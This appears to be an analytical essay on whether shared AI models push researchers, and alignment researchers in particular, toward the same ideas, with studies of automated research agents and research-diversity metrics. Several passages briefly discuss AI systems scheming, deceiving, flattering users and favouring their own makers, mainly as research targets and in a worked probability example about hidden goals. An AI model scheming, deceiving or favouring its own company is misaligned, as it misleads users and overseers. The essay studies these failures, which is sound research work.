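Artiles and colleagues developed a method for finding research directions that make sense but that researchers are unlikely to think of. They used a language model to reduce 16,068 papers to 273 recurring concepts and methods, then trained two much smaller models. One scores a set of concepts for coherence, meaning how plausibly they could appear together in a paper. The other scores the set for availability by comparing it with the past work of 39,791 authors. A set is unavailable if even the authors whose work is closest to it have done little like it.

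After putting both scores on the same scale, the method ranks every combination by

(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

where a higher β favours less obvious ideas. Artiles and colleagues set β to 0.7, ranked all 3.35 million combinations of three concepts and had Claude turn the top 300 into proposals. By the Vendi Score, these amounted to 225 distinct ideas. Claude's own choices amounted to 57 when it made them in separate conversations and 198 when it made them all in one. Random combinations scored 250.

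The measure counts shared concepts, so the method does more than vary the wording. The evidence that the ideas are useful is weaker. Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated ten ideas from each source, and the method tied with Claude at 4.03 for overall quality. But random combinations scored 3.75, which suggests that a skilled writer can make almost any combination sound reasonable.

Artiles and colleagues also trained the system on papers from before 2025 and checked its predictions against papers from 2025. With β at 0.4, its top 10,000 combinations included 40 that first appeared in those papers, compared with about 12 expected by chance. This shows that the scores can help identify plausible new combinations. However, researchers thought of all 40 within a year, so the test doesn't show whether the ideas they would otherwise have missed are any good.

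Variety can also decrease after the ideas have been generated. Artiles and colleagues had an automated system develop ten ideas from each source, run small experiments and write reports. Only two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but eight of the final reports were. None of the new method's ideas or reports were about interpretability. Researchers in a field that hands whole projects to AI systems would therefore need to check the finished work for convergence too.

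Two labs that run this method with the same papers and settings will get the same ranking, so they would need to take different parts of the list to avoid pursuing the same ideas.

### Coordinating suggestions across researchers

A better prompt doesn't tell a researcher what the model has suggested to others. Xu and colleagues built a system called DivAlign that compares suggestions across a group. It tries to remove overlaps like the two matching pairs in their pilot, which had no coordination, without giving people projects that don't suit them. It has four steps:

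1. A model summarizes each researcher's past work, tools and open problems from their biography and up to 15 publications.
2. The model proposes five directions for each researcher.
3. It scores each direction from 0 to 1 for fit, which is the average of three ratings: whether the researcher could carry it out, whether they know enough to judge the relevant literature, and how much they would learn.
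4. The system assigns one direction to each researcher, subtracting a penalty for similarity to directions it has already assigned.

Only the last step involves more than one researcher. The system considers all the remaining researchers and their candidates, and picks the pairing with the highest value of

fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest direction already assigned

Suppose it has already given one researcher a project on uncertainty in medical scans, and a second researcher has two candidates.

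| Second researcher's candidate | Fit | Similarity to the assigned project | Penalty | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty in X-ray analysis | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Detecting faulty scanner settings | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.70 |

Based on fit alone, the second researcher would get the X-ray project. With the penalty, they get the project on scanner settings, which fits slightly less well. They would get the X-ray project only if its fit were more than 0.12 higher.

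When Xu and colleagues penalized average similarity instead of similarity to the closest match, the similarity of nearest neighbours was 0.660, almost the same as without coordination.

They tested the system on the profiles of 95 AI researchers from five subfields.

| Method | Mean similarity of nearest neighbours | Mean similarity of all pairs | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One suggestion based on a short biography | 0.704 | 0.331 | 0.752 |
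| Best-fitting of five, without coordination | 0.663 | 0.303 | 0.774 |
| One of five, with coordination | 0.608 | 0.294 | 0.773 |

Coordination reduced similarity from 0.663 to 0.608, with fit almost unchanged. The rest of the improvement came from generating several candidates based on detailed profiles. A stronger model didn't solve the problem by itself. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the directions instead of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the uncoordinated suggestions were more alike, at 0.689, and coordination reduced this to 0.620.

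The stable fit score is less reassuring than it looks because models did all the scoring and often disagreed about which direction suited a person best. When Sonnet rescored the same candidates, its top choice matched Haiku's for only 29 of the 95 researchers, compared with about 19 expected by chance. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that most researchers had several suitable options, but the scores could also be too noisy to detect a loss of fit.

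Some evidence suggests that the directions differed in more than wording. In 64 blind comparisons between two sets of five directions, 16 AI researchers preferred DivAlign's set more often for breadth, distinctness and quality. However, the other sets came from the short biographies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordination. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and Si and colleagues found that ratings can fall substantially after ideas are carried out.

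The penalty also does not depend on how promising a direction is. In the earlier example with 50 researchers and two approaches, the best division put 31 people on the stronger approach, but DivAlign would penalize every similar assignment after the first. A field would need to relax the penalty for directions that benefit from several teams. Somebody would also have to collect everyone's suggestions, which is easier within a university or a funding programme than across competing labs that use different companies' models.

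### Spreading research funding

Funders already see proposals from many researchers at once, so they could lower a proposal's review score when it overlaps with others. They could also reserve money for neglected approaches or limit how many projects they support in any one direction. Another option is a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest.

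Suppose 100 proposals pass review, 60 of them on the same popular direction, and the funder can support 20. If reviewers slightly prefer the popular direction, a strict ranking could give it all 20 grants. A lottery would give it 12 on average. With a limit of five grants per direction, at least 15 would go to other work.

A lottery therefore stops the final ranking from adding to the concentration, but it preserves any existing concentration. If a shared model has led 60% of applicants to the same direction, about 60% of the grants will go to it. Reviewers can also reject unusual proposals before the draw. Qian and colleagues found that NIH proposals with more AI use were both less distinctive and more likely to get funding, which makes this plausible but doesn't show that reviewers were rewarding familiarity.

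A limit or a penalty can correct concentration among the applicants, but its effect depends on how the funder defines a direction. If funders reward proposals that look different, researchers have a reason to describe a popular project in unusual terms, which a chatbot can do in seconds. Reviewers would have to compare the problems and methods, since new wording alone could make a proposal look novel by its embedding score. Funders can't use a lottery or a limit to support a good direction that nobody proposes, so they might also need to invite applications on neglected problems.

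## How varied alignment research is, and how its researchers use models

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as intended. The work ranges from making chatbots more honest to developing mathematical theories of goal-directed behaviour. Researchers often disagree about what the central problem is, so advice from the same AI model could influence which problems they work on as well as how they try to solve them.

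### A field before its first paradigm

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science rests on a paradigm, an achievement that shows researchers which problems are worth solving, how to work on them and what counts as a solution. Before a field has one, rival schools start from their own first principles and collect different facts. In Kuhn's example of early 18th-century research on electricity, some investigators treated attraction as the basic phenomenon, others considered repulsion equally basic, and a third group concentrated on conduction. The field gained a shared paradigm only after Benjamin Franklin and his successors developed a theory that could account for nearly all of these effects.

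John Wentworth and Adam Shimi, who both work on alignment theory, have called their field preparadigmatic. Kirchner and colleagues (2022) analysed a large collection of papers and forum posts in *Researching Alignment Research*. They also noted a "lack of unifying paradigms" and found no accepted division into subfields.

Not everyone considers the whole field pre-paradigmatic. In 2025 the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey argued that efforts to reverse-engineer neural networks already have a paradigm, although its latest phase is in crisis. Researchers also share public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), so different groups can compare results. But they can accept a benchmark without agreeing that a better score makes a model safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*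 that alignment also involves important "fuzzy" tasks, and that people struggle to judge the results of many of them.

### How many approaches there are

Kirchner and colleagues used an algorithm to group the alignment literature and found five clusters: agents that act in an environment, theoretical foundations, systems that work as tools, governance, and human values. They also found that the field had grown from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400, and that a few authors were especially prolific.

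The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a more recent map of the field by the research consultancy Arb Research, covers the year to November 2025. It divides the field into research agendas, meaning bodies of work with similar methods, aims or people. It records published outputs for 74 agendas, not counting its separate lists for individual companies.

| Heading in the review | Agendas | Listed outputs | Share of outputs |
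| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding and controlling a model's behaviour | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Several agents or many people's values | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to solve alignment | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Systems that are safe by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |

Based on these outputs, the effective number of agendas is about 42. The four largest are testing models by attacking them, breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable features, measuring capabilities, and reverse engineering. Together they account for 22% of the outputs. Counting the seven headings as the directions instead gives an effective number of 4.5. Either number could be far off, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, put some work in several lists, and mostly captured problems that someone can already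 write a paper about.

Counting people would make the field look far more concentrated. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff, mostly in companies' post-training teams, work on iterative alignment, their term for adjusting models by optimizing their output. They estimate that between two and 20 work on *Weak-to-strong generalization*, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones. If 500 people worked on iterative alignment, which accounts for two entries in the list, and ten worked on each of the other 72 agendas, the effective number would be about 6.

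Some problems also attract many more agendas than others. The review's *Orthodox Problems* page lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address corrigibility, an AI system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down.

An algorithm found the five clusters and people drew up the 74 agendas, so the higher count doesn't show that the field has become more varied. Other maps divide the field differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* separates risk assessment from the development of trustworthy systems, then divides development into specifying, building and verifying a system. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, starts with value learning, and he warns that the taxonomy probably favours the areas he knows best. *Ten Hard Problems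 in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) notes that alignment researchers also use different names and dispute one another's hypotheses.

### Why researchers cluster without AI advice

Alignment researchers have many reasons to work on the same things even without asking models for ideas. A few large companies employ many of them and control access to the most capable systems, which makes it easier to study the problems those companies care about. Philanthropic funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is the field's largest philanthropic funder, and it also paid for the *Shallow review*, which newcomers use to see what they could work on.

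Training programmes often pair new researchers with established mentors, who naturally suggest projects close to their own. In 2022, by contrast, Shimi set up an incubator called Refine to help people develop new approaches instead of joining existing ones.

Striking results also attract researchers. One study found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave much more broadly. This finding started a research agenda called emergent misalignment, and the *Shallow review* lists 17 outputs on it from roughly its first year. Researchers could be following a fashion, but they could equally be responding sensibly to an important discovery.

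Much of the field also reads the same website, the Alignment Forum. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents considered it their main place to share research. A popular post there can expose a large part of the field to the same idea within days, much as a widely used chatbot might.

### What alignment researchers use models for

The documented uses of models in alignment research are mostly help with searching, coding and writing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had 28 safety researchers compete against AI agents. The researchers could use AI assistants to find papers and write up their ideas, but had to come up with the concept themselves. This suggests that such help is ordinary, but it doesn't show how often researchers take the concept from a model when no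 rule forbids it.

Models can also influence researchers who never consult one. The *Shallow review* was written by humans, who disclosed that they had used language models for some of the work. A commenter reported that the three outputs the review listed for their own research had correct links but titles that seemed invented, and suspected a language model was responsible. Those titles could have misled a newcomer who looked up the agenda.

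In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of specific research ideas for AI agents to test. Many of the ideas were variations on self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this imbalance but didn't eliminate it. Many ideas that sounded principled also turned out not to work.

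None of this shows how common it is for alignment researchers to brainstorm with AI models. Anthropic's website features results from a survey of 1,260 social scientists about their use of AI and coding agents. The simplest way to find out would be to survey alignment researchers and ask separately about ideas, code and writing.

### Nine agents on one problem

Some alignment researchers now have models choose the approach as well as carry it out. The Anthropic Fellows Program, in which people do research projects with the company, contributed to at least three such systems in 2026. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes one that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias. Two later studies also measured how varied the agents' ideas were.

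In the study by Wen and colleagues, agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, much as people might one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(strong model's result − weak teacher's result) / (result with correct labels − weak teacher's result)

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75, because it recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points between them.

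Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents each. Each agent on one team got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight, while the agents on the other team got none. Claude sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families of methods, and Wen and colleagues used entropy to track how evenly the agents were spread across them.

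The team of agents without directions quickly concentrated on a few families of methods, especially self-training. The team with directions kept its methods more varied, improved faster and ended with a higher score. Its best method scored 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent seven days tuning existing methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team without directions still reached almost three times the human score.

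The comparison involved only one team of each kind, so chance could account for some of the difference in scores. Some of the difference in variety also comes from the starting directions, which put the agents in different families of approaches. Still, the comparison is good evidence that copies of one model can converge on similar approaches to an open alignment problem, and that a vague instruction may be enough to make them try different ones.

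### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

Chen and colleagues gave agents ten narrower problems, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked together on each problem. They started from a shared survey of the literature, saw one another's results and had about 30 minutes of training on one processor for each method. Across all runs, they proposed 1,601 methods.

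The 28 researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

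Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing scores and the people couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best favours lucky attempts.

The scoring made the lack of feedback especially harmful to people's scores. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements on them, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. An agent could notice the weak benchmark and try again, but a person's idea kept its score of zero. Methods that damaged a model's general abilities also scored zero. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero.

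Within each problem, the agents used very similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization. Chen and colleagues call each problem a "method monoculture" and attribute the convergence to the dominant literature. On two problems, though, the agents switched to preference optimization when it worked better.

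Pooling the ten problems hides much of this uniformity, because different methods dominated different problems. Overall, 56% of methods used supervised fine-tuning, 28% preference optimization and 14% self-distillation, which gives an effective number of about 2.4, compared with barely above 1 for sycophancy alone. A survey of the whole field could likewise look varied even if everyone working on a given problem used the same method.

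Chen and colleagues also sorted the methods for each problem into seven to ten finer families. Normalized entropy stayed near 0.5, which corresponds to roughly three equally common families, and fell slightly over a run. So the agents varied the details more than the 98% figure suggests.

The experiment's conditions probably contributed to the convergence, along with the model. The time limit made reinforcement learning impractical, the rules forbade learning from a stronger model, and the agents were supposed to build on one another's results. People under the same conditions might have converged too, but 30 human ideas, or about four per problem, are too few to tell.

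### Did more variety help?

On these problems, how broadly the agents searched had no clear relation to their scores. Giving five agents different human ideas to start from didn't help either, although different starting directions had helped Wen and colleagues' agents.

The type of direction the agents were given may explain this. Wen and colleagues' agents got vague suggestions and worked out the details themselves, but Chen and colleagues' agents had to implement a specific idea before they could move on. The problems also differed. Researchers already have well-tested methods for reducing sycophancy, so an agent that starts with the standard one may lose little. On a more open problem, the obvious method could be a poor choice. Neither explanation has been properly tested, and with so few teams, the difference between the studies could partly be chance.

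Chen and colleagues also tried rejecting any method that a language model didn't rate as novel enough. The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, so by this measure they were no more novel than the agents' usual methods. The novel methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. In a separate audit with simulated conversations, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse.

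## Whether convergence would help or harm alignment research

The agents in these experiments made progress on problems that already had a score, even when nearly all of them used the same method. Shared advice looks most dangerous on problems that have no score, which make up much of alignment research.

### The argument for harm

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Alignment researchers will take ideas for what to work on from the same few models.
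2. Those ideas will cluster in a few directions.
3. Researchers will follow them.
4. The field lacks tests that would expose a mistake most of its members share.
5. So important approaches may go unexplored, and nobody will notice in time.

Nobody has measured how often alignment researchers ask models what to work on, and experienced ones may have little reason to. *LLMs for Alignment Research*, a GPT-4-era forum post, describes a common experience that chatting with models about safety research "did not feel fruitful", though it recommends trying better prompts and specialized training. Newer models still aren't good judges of research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. The estimate for human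 experts was 77%.

Newcomers are more likely to ask a model for ideas because they have less experience to draw on. When a company hands a whole project to AI agents, a model chooses the approach whether or not it has good judgement. The first premise is therefore doubtful for experienced researchers, plausible for newcomers and true by design for much automated research.

Model suggestions might also be less concentrated than the field already is. In *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, a forum discussion, people disagreed about whether the field was a monoculture long before chatbots. One commenter rejected the idea because they had started working on AI safety before reading Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence*, and despite disliking the approach of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organizations. If the field is that narrow,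 a model's ideas could broaden it, as AI examples broadened the ideas of people who had been reading each other's.

The evidence still suggests that models' own ideas cluster. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than people's in all five datasets it examined. Telling a model which directions are crowded may not help much. Zhong and colleagues gave some of their agents a map of automated research that listed the most common tasks and methods, with their shares of recent papers. The proposals from these agents covered only three more tasks than those from agents without the map. But no one has compared the variety of models' suggestions with that of alignment research itself.

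Researchers would also have to act on the suggestions, and they disagree about which ones are good. For their benchmark, Baig and colleagues had ten safety researchers score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each one. When two proposals addressed the same question, a researcher's preference between them matched another scorer's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussing the proposals with a partner didn't raise agreement with people outside the pair, except when a researcher felt strongly confident afterwards, in which case agreement was 68%.

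Disagreement on this scale should help keep researchers' choices varied. But it also removes a safeguard, because someone who can't tell which of two proposals is better has little reason to reject the one the model ranks first. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so they might agree more after proper thought.

The field does have tests for some problems. In the experiment with ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues checked the agents' top methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and all ten beat the untrained model. The gains also held on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. When agents optimized for a single benchmark, the other tests showed that the result didn't generalize. Researchers who all made the same mistake on one of these problems would have a good chance of discovering it.

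They would have a much smaller chance on problems without benchmarks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely test an advanced system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the advanced system. Scientists have made such judgements badly even in fields with better tests. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon it. Physicists had time to correct their mistake, but alignment researchers who wrongly declared a system safe might not.

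Finally, a research community that stuck to what models proposed could miss work that is just as promising. In the four areas Zhong and colleagues studied, none of which was alignment, reviewers gave human papers that no model proposal matched 72 out of 100 for expected success, slightly above the 69 for papers that did have a match. Model proposals that matched no human paper scored only 47, which might suggest that unexplored approaches are not worth exploring. However, that score is for models' unusual ideas, and the field stands to lose people's.

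The argument is therefore much stronger for newcomers and AI agents working on problems without tests than for experienced researchers working on problems that have tests.

### What a small field could gain

A field can also be too fragmented. If only a handful of people work on an agenda, there may be no one else with the skills to check a surprising result or build on it. The formal models of how to divide researchers also imply that small fields do better when researchers concentrate on fewer agendas.

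Chen and colleagues found some direct evidence that common ground helps. Their agents, working on sycophancy, closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they could see each other's results, and 17.1% in the matching run when they couldn't. They closed 29.4% with a shared literature survey, and 20.7% in the matching run without it. Each condition was run only once, so chance could explain either difference. The agents were also copies of one model, and such copies may gain more from sharing than people who think differently from one another.

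Kuhn's account of science offers a more general reason to welcome convergence. Researchers who share a paradigm don't have to defend their starting point in every paper, so they can do detailed work that others can build on. They also have precise expectations, which makes it easier to notice a result that doesn't fit. But in Kuhn's examples, such as Franklin's theory of electricity, researchers came to agree because of an achievement. If they agreed only because a chatbot had sent them all to the same agenda, they might do careful work within a framework that no such achievement supported.

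Models could also help newcomers avoid repeating old mistakes, but only if someone wrote those mistakes down and the record reached the models' training data or search results. The forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that MIRI was long the central point for people with alignment ideas, yet in some research areas nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried or why it failed. Automated research could improve the record, since Wen and colleagues note that their agents log every failed attempt by default. However, a model might present an approach as refuted when researchers only tested it badly, as may have happened with the bacterial theory of ulcers.

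The evidence that models supply outside ideas is mixed. In the biomedical experiment, they drew on few fields unless the prompt made them look for distant analogies. But Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in several directions the researchers had expected to fail. One method kept only the training examples whose labels fitted patterns inside the stronger model, and recovered 75% of the performance gap. If models correct researchers' pessimism about neglected approaches, following the models' advice could make the field more varied.

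Whether convergence helps also depends on how much time researchers have. Baig and colleagues worry that new risks could emerge faster than researchers can reduce them. If a company has to decide about a system within a year, one finished method is more useful than ten promising early ones. But a short deadline also leaves less time to recover from a bad choice, so urgency favours convergence only when there is already good evidence for the approach.

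### Agreement from evidence and agreement from an adviser

Agreement among researchers is stronger evidence when they reached a conclusion separately than when they took it from the same model. The difference can be large when researchers combine many results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%.

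Now suppose all ten papers depend on one assumption about how AI systems work. The assumption has a 20% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the papers would look equally reassuring whether or not the system was scheming. The relative likelihood of ten reassuring papers is then

0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.201

and the probability of scheming is 0.201 / 1.201, or about 17%. Another hundred papers that depended on the same assumption would leave it at about 17%. But if five of the original ten depended on a different assumption, with its own independent 20% chance of being wrong, the probability would fall to about 5%. In this example, a second line of research is worth more than any number of additional papers on the first.

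Models are only one source of this problem. Bowkis and colleagues also list biases that human reviewers share, and methods and concepts common to the whole field. AI agents could make the problem worse because they share weights and training data and can produce many more papers. Researchers who take their assumptions from the same model could create a milder version of it, even if they do all the work themselves.

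The timing of a shift can help show whether researchers agree because of evidence or because they consult the same AI model. If evidence caused the shift, researchers should adopt the new direction after others have replicated a result, and some should abandon it if later tests go badly. If a shared model caused it, they may shift before there is much evidence, perhaps soon after a new model comes out. The automated researchers showed signs of both, since they started with methods from the dominant literature but switched to another method on two problems when it worked better.

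### Errors that models might share with the field

Models may steer people towards approaches that already have a large literature. Of the possible errors specific to alignment, this one has the best evidence. For sycophancy, nearly all of the agents' methods built on an earlier technique that trains a model on synthetic examples of not giving in to the user. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with a published way of editing a model's internal tendency to refuse. Models' preference for highly cited papers is further evidence. An alignment approach that exists mostly in a few forum posts is therefore at a disadvantage. Still, human researchers read the same literature and might have converged on the same approaches.

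A model might also favour the research programme of the company that made it. The evidence for this is indirect and inconsistent. Across 72 experiments, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives in word-association tasks. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some companies' models, but not all, play down their own company's controversies more than other companies'. But *Value Leakage* (2026) found no favouritism in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, whose estimates of the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035 stayed the same when the post they were responding to tagged OpenAI.

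None of these tests involved research advice. A model from Anthropic that recommended Anthropic's interpretability work might do so out of self-preference, or because the company publishes a lot of it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* found that when experimenters told a model it was a different company's system, its preferences followed the assigned identity. Researchers could therefore ask a model for alignment directions, tell it that another company had made it, and ask again. If its recommendations moved towards the other company's agenda, the size of the literature couldn't explain the change.

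The most troubling possibility is that a model overlooks the failures that researchers want to understand. The forum post *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tested seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI on four recent alignment papers. The models saw only each paper's main claim and had to propose the remaining experiments. With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models together found all eight hidden claims of one paper, but only two of the seven in another, on misalignment that appears only under certain conditions. The other five claims in that paper concerned inoculation prompting, a training technique. Revealing one of these claims hardly helped the models find the rest.

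Models from different companies seem to share this blind spot, but four papers are a small sample, and no human researchers tried the same task. A commenter also worried that the models hadn't had enough help to do their best. Even if the models do have a blind spot about follow-up experiments, that wouldn't show that they overlook their own faults.

*TASTE* found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. On 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question, removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points. A model with this bias may help a researcher pursue a badly framed question instead of challenging the framing, which is close to sycophancy, a known alignment failure. This is only an analogy, and no study has tested whether a model's faults distort its advice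 about how to study those faults.

### Many groups improving one method

Suppose 20 groups ask a model how to reduce sycophancy, and it suggests the same training method to all of them. The groups can compare scores, share code and find out which details matter. If the method has a serious flaw, 20 attempts are more likely to reveal it than one. Several companies may also be able to use the result, because they build their systems in similar ways.

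Early evidence suggests that known methods can accomplish a lot. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, which could not propose new training methods, create data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only those failures, so the result is weak evidence about alignment in general.

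The groups would still benefit from varying the conditions of their tests. Wen and colleagues found that one of their agents' methods, which estimates where a weak teacher's labels are likely to be wrong, recovered 78% of the performance gap on small models. When they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect that they applied it poorly. If all 20 groups had used the same small models and the same dataset, they could have agreed on the method without learning that its gains might not carry over to a larger model.

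Convergence on the method is therefore likely to help here, as long as the groups use different models, datasets and tests. A few people should also keep working on alternatives in case progress stops.

### Looking for a failure nobody has described

Now suppose the 20 groups ask which undiscovered failure mode to look for. No benchmark can rank the answers, because researchers have to describe a failure before they can build a test for it. For instance, nobody had a benchmark for emergent misalignment before researchers noticed it.

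When groups search for new failures, the second to discover a failure adds much less than the first, because everyone can look for it once one group has described it. If a model leads all 20 groups to investigate the same five suspected failures, the field loses most of the benefit of having 20 groups.

Researchers also need different expectations to test a new explanation properly. *Emergent Misalignment* had to rule out simpler explanations, such as that the training had just disabled the model's safeguards. It showed that the model still refused harmful requests. Researchers who approach a problem differently are more likely to think of different objections. If they all ask the same model what could be wrong with a result, they may all miss the same objection.

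Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast new failures from those of earlier generations of models. This could help the field prepare, but if everyone trusted a single forecaster, the failures it missed would be even less likely to get attention. A model could also produce a much longer list of possible failures than a person would, and researchers who divided such a list among themselves might search more widely than they do now. The harm comes from researchers using the model's top suggestions to decide where to search.

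A varied search is most valuable before anyone has described a particular alignment failure. Once someone has, it makes sense for several groups to converge on it, replicate the finding, build benchmarks and improve the most promising remedy.

### What to look for

Some observations would help to show which effect is larger in practice.

| Observation | Suggests that convergence helps | Suggests that convergence harms |
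| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores on tests that nobody optimized for | They rise along with the main benchmarks | They stall while the main benchmarks improve |
| When researchers enter a popular direction | After others replicate its results | Before there are results, or soon after a new model's release |
| Why researchers leave a direction | Published tests went badly | Models stopped suggesting it |
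| Who discovers new failures | People in popular directions, at least in proportion to their numbers | Mostly people who chose their direction without a model |
| What happens when someone revisits a neglected approach | It usually fails for the reasons already on record | It often works |

The test in the last row would show most directly whether the field is missing something. A funder could choose a few neglected approaches at random and pay capable groups to give each a fair trial. Random choice matters because researchers who volunteer to revive neglected approaches will pick the ones they already think can work.
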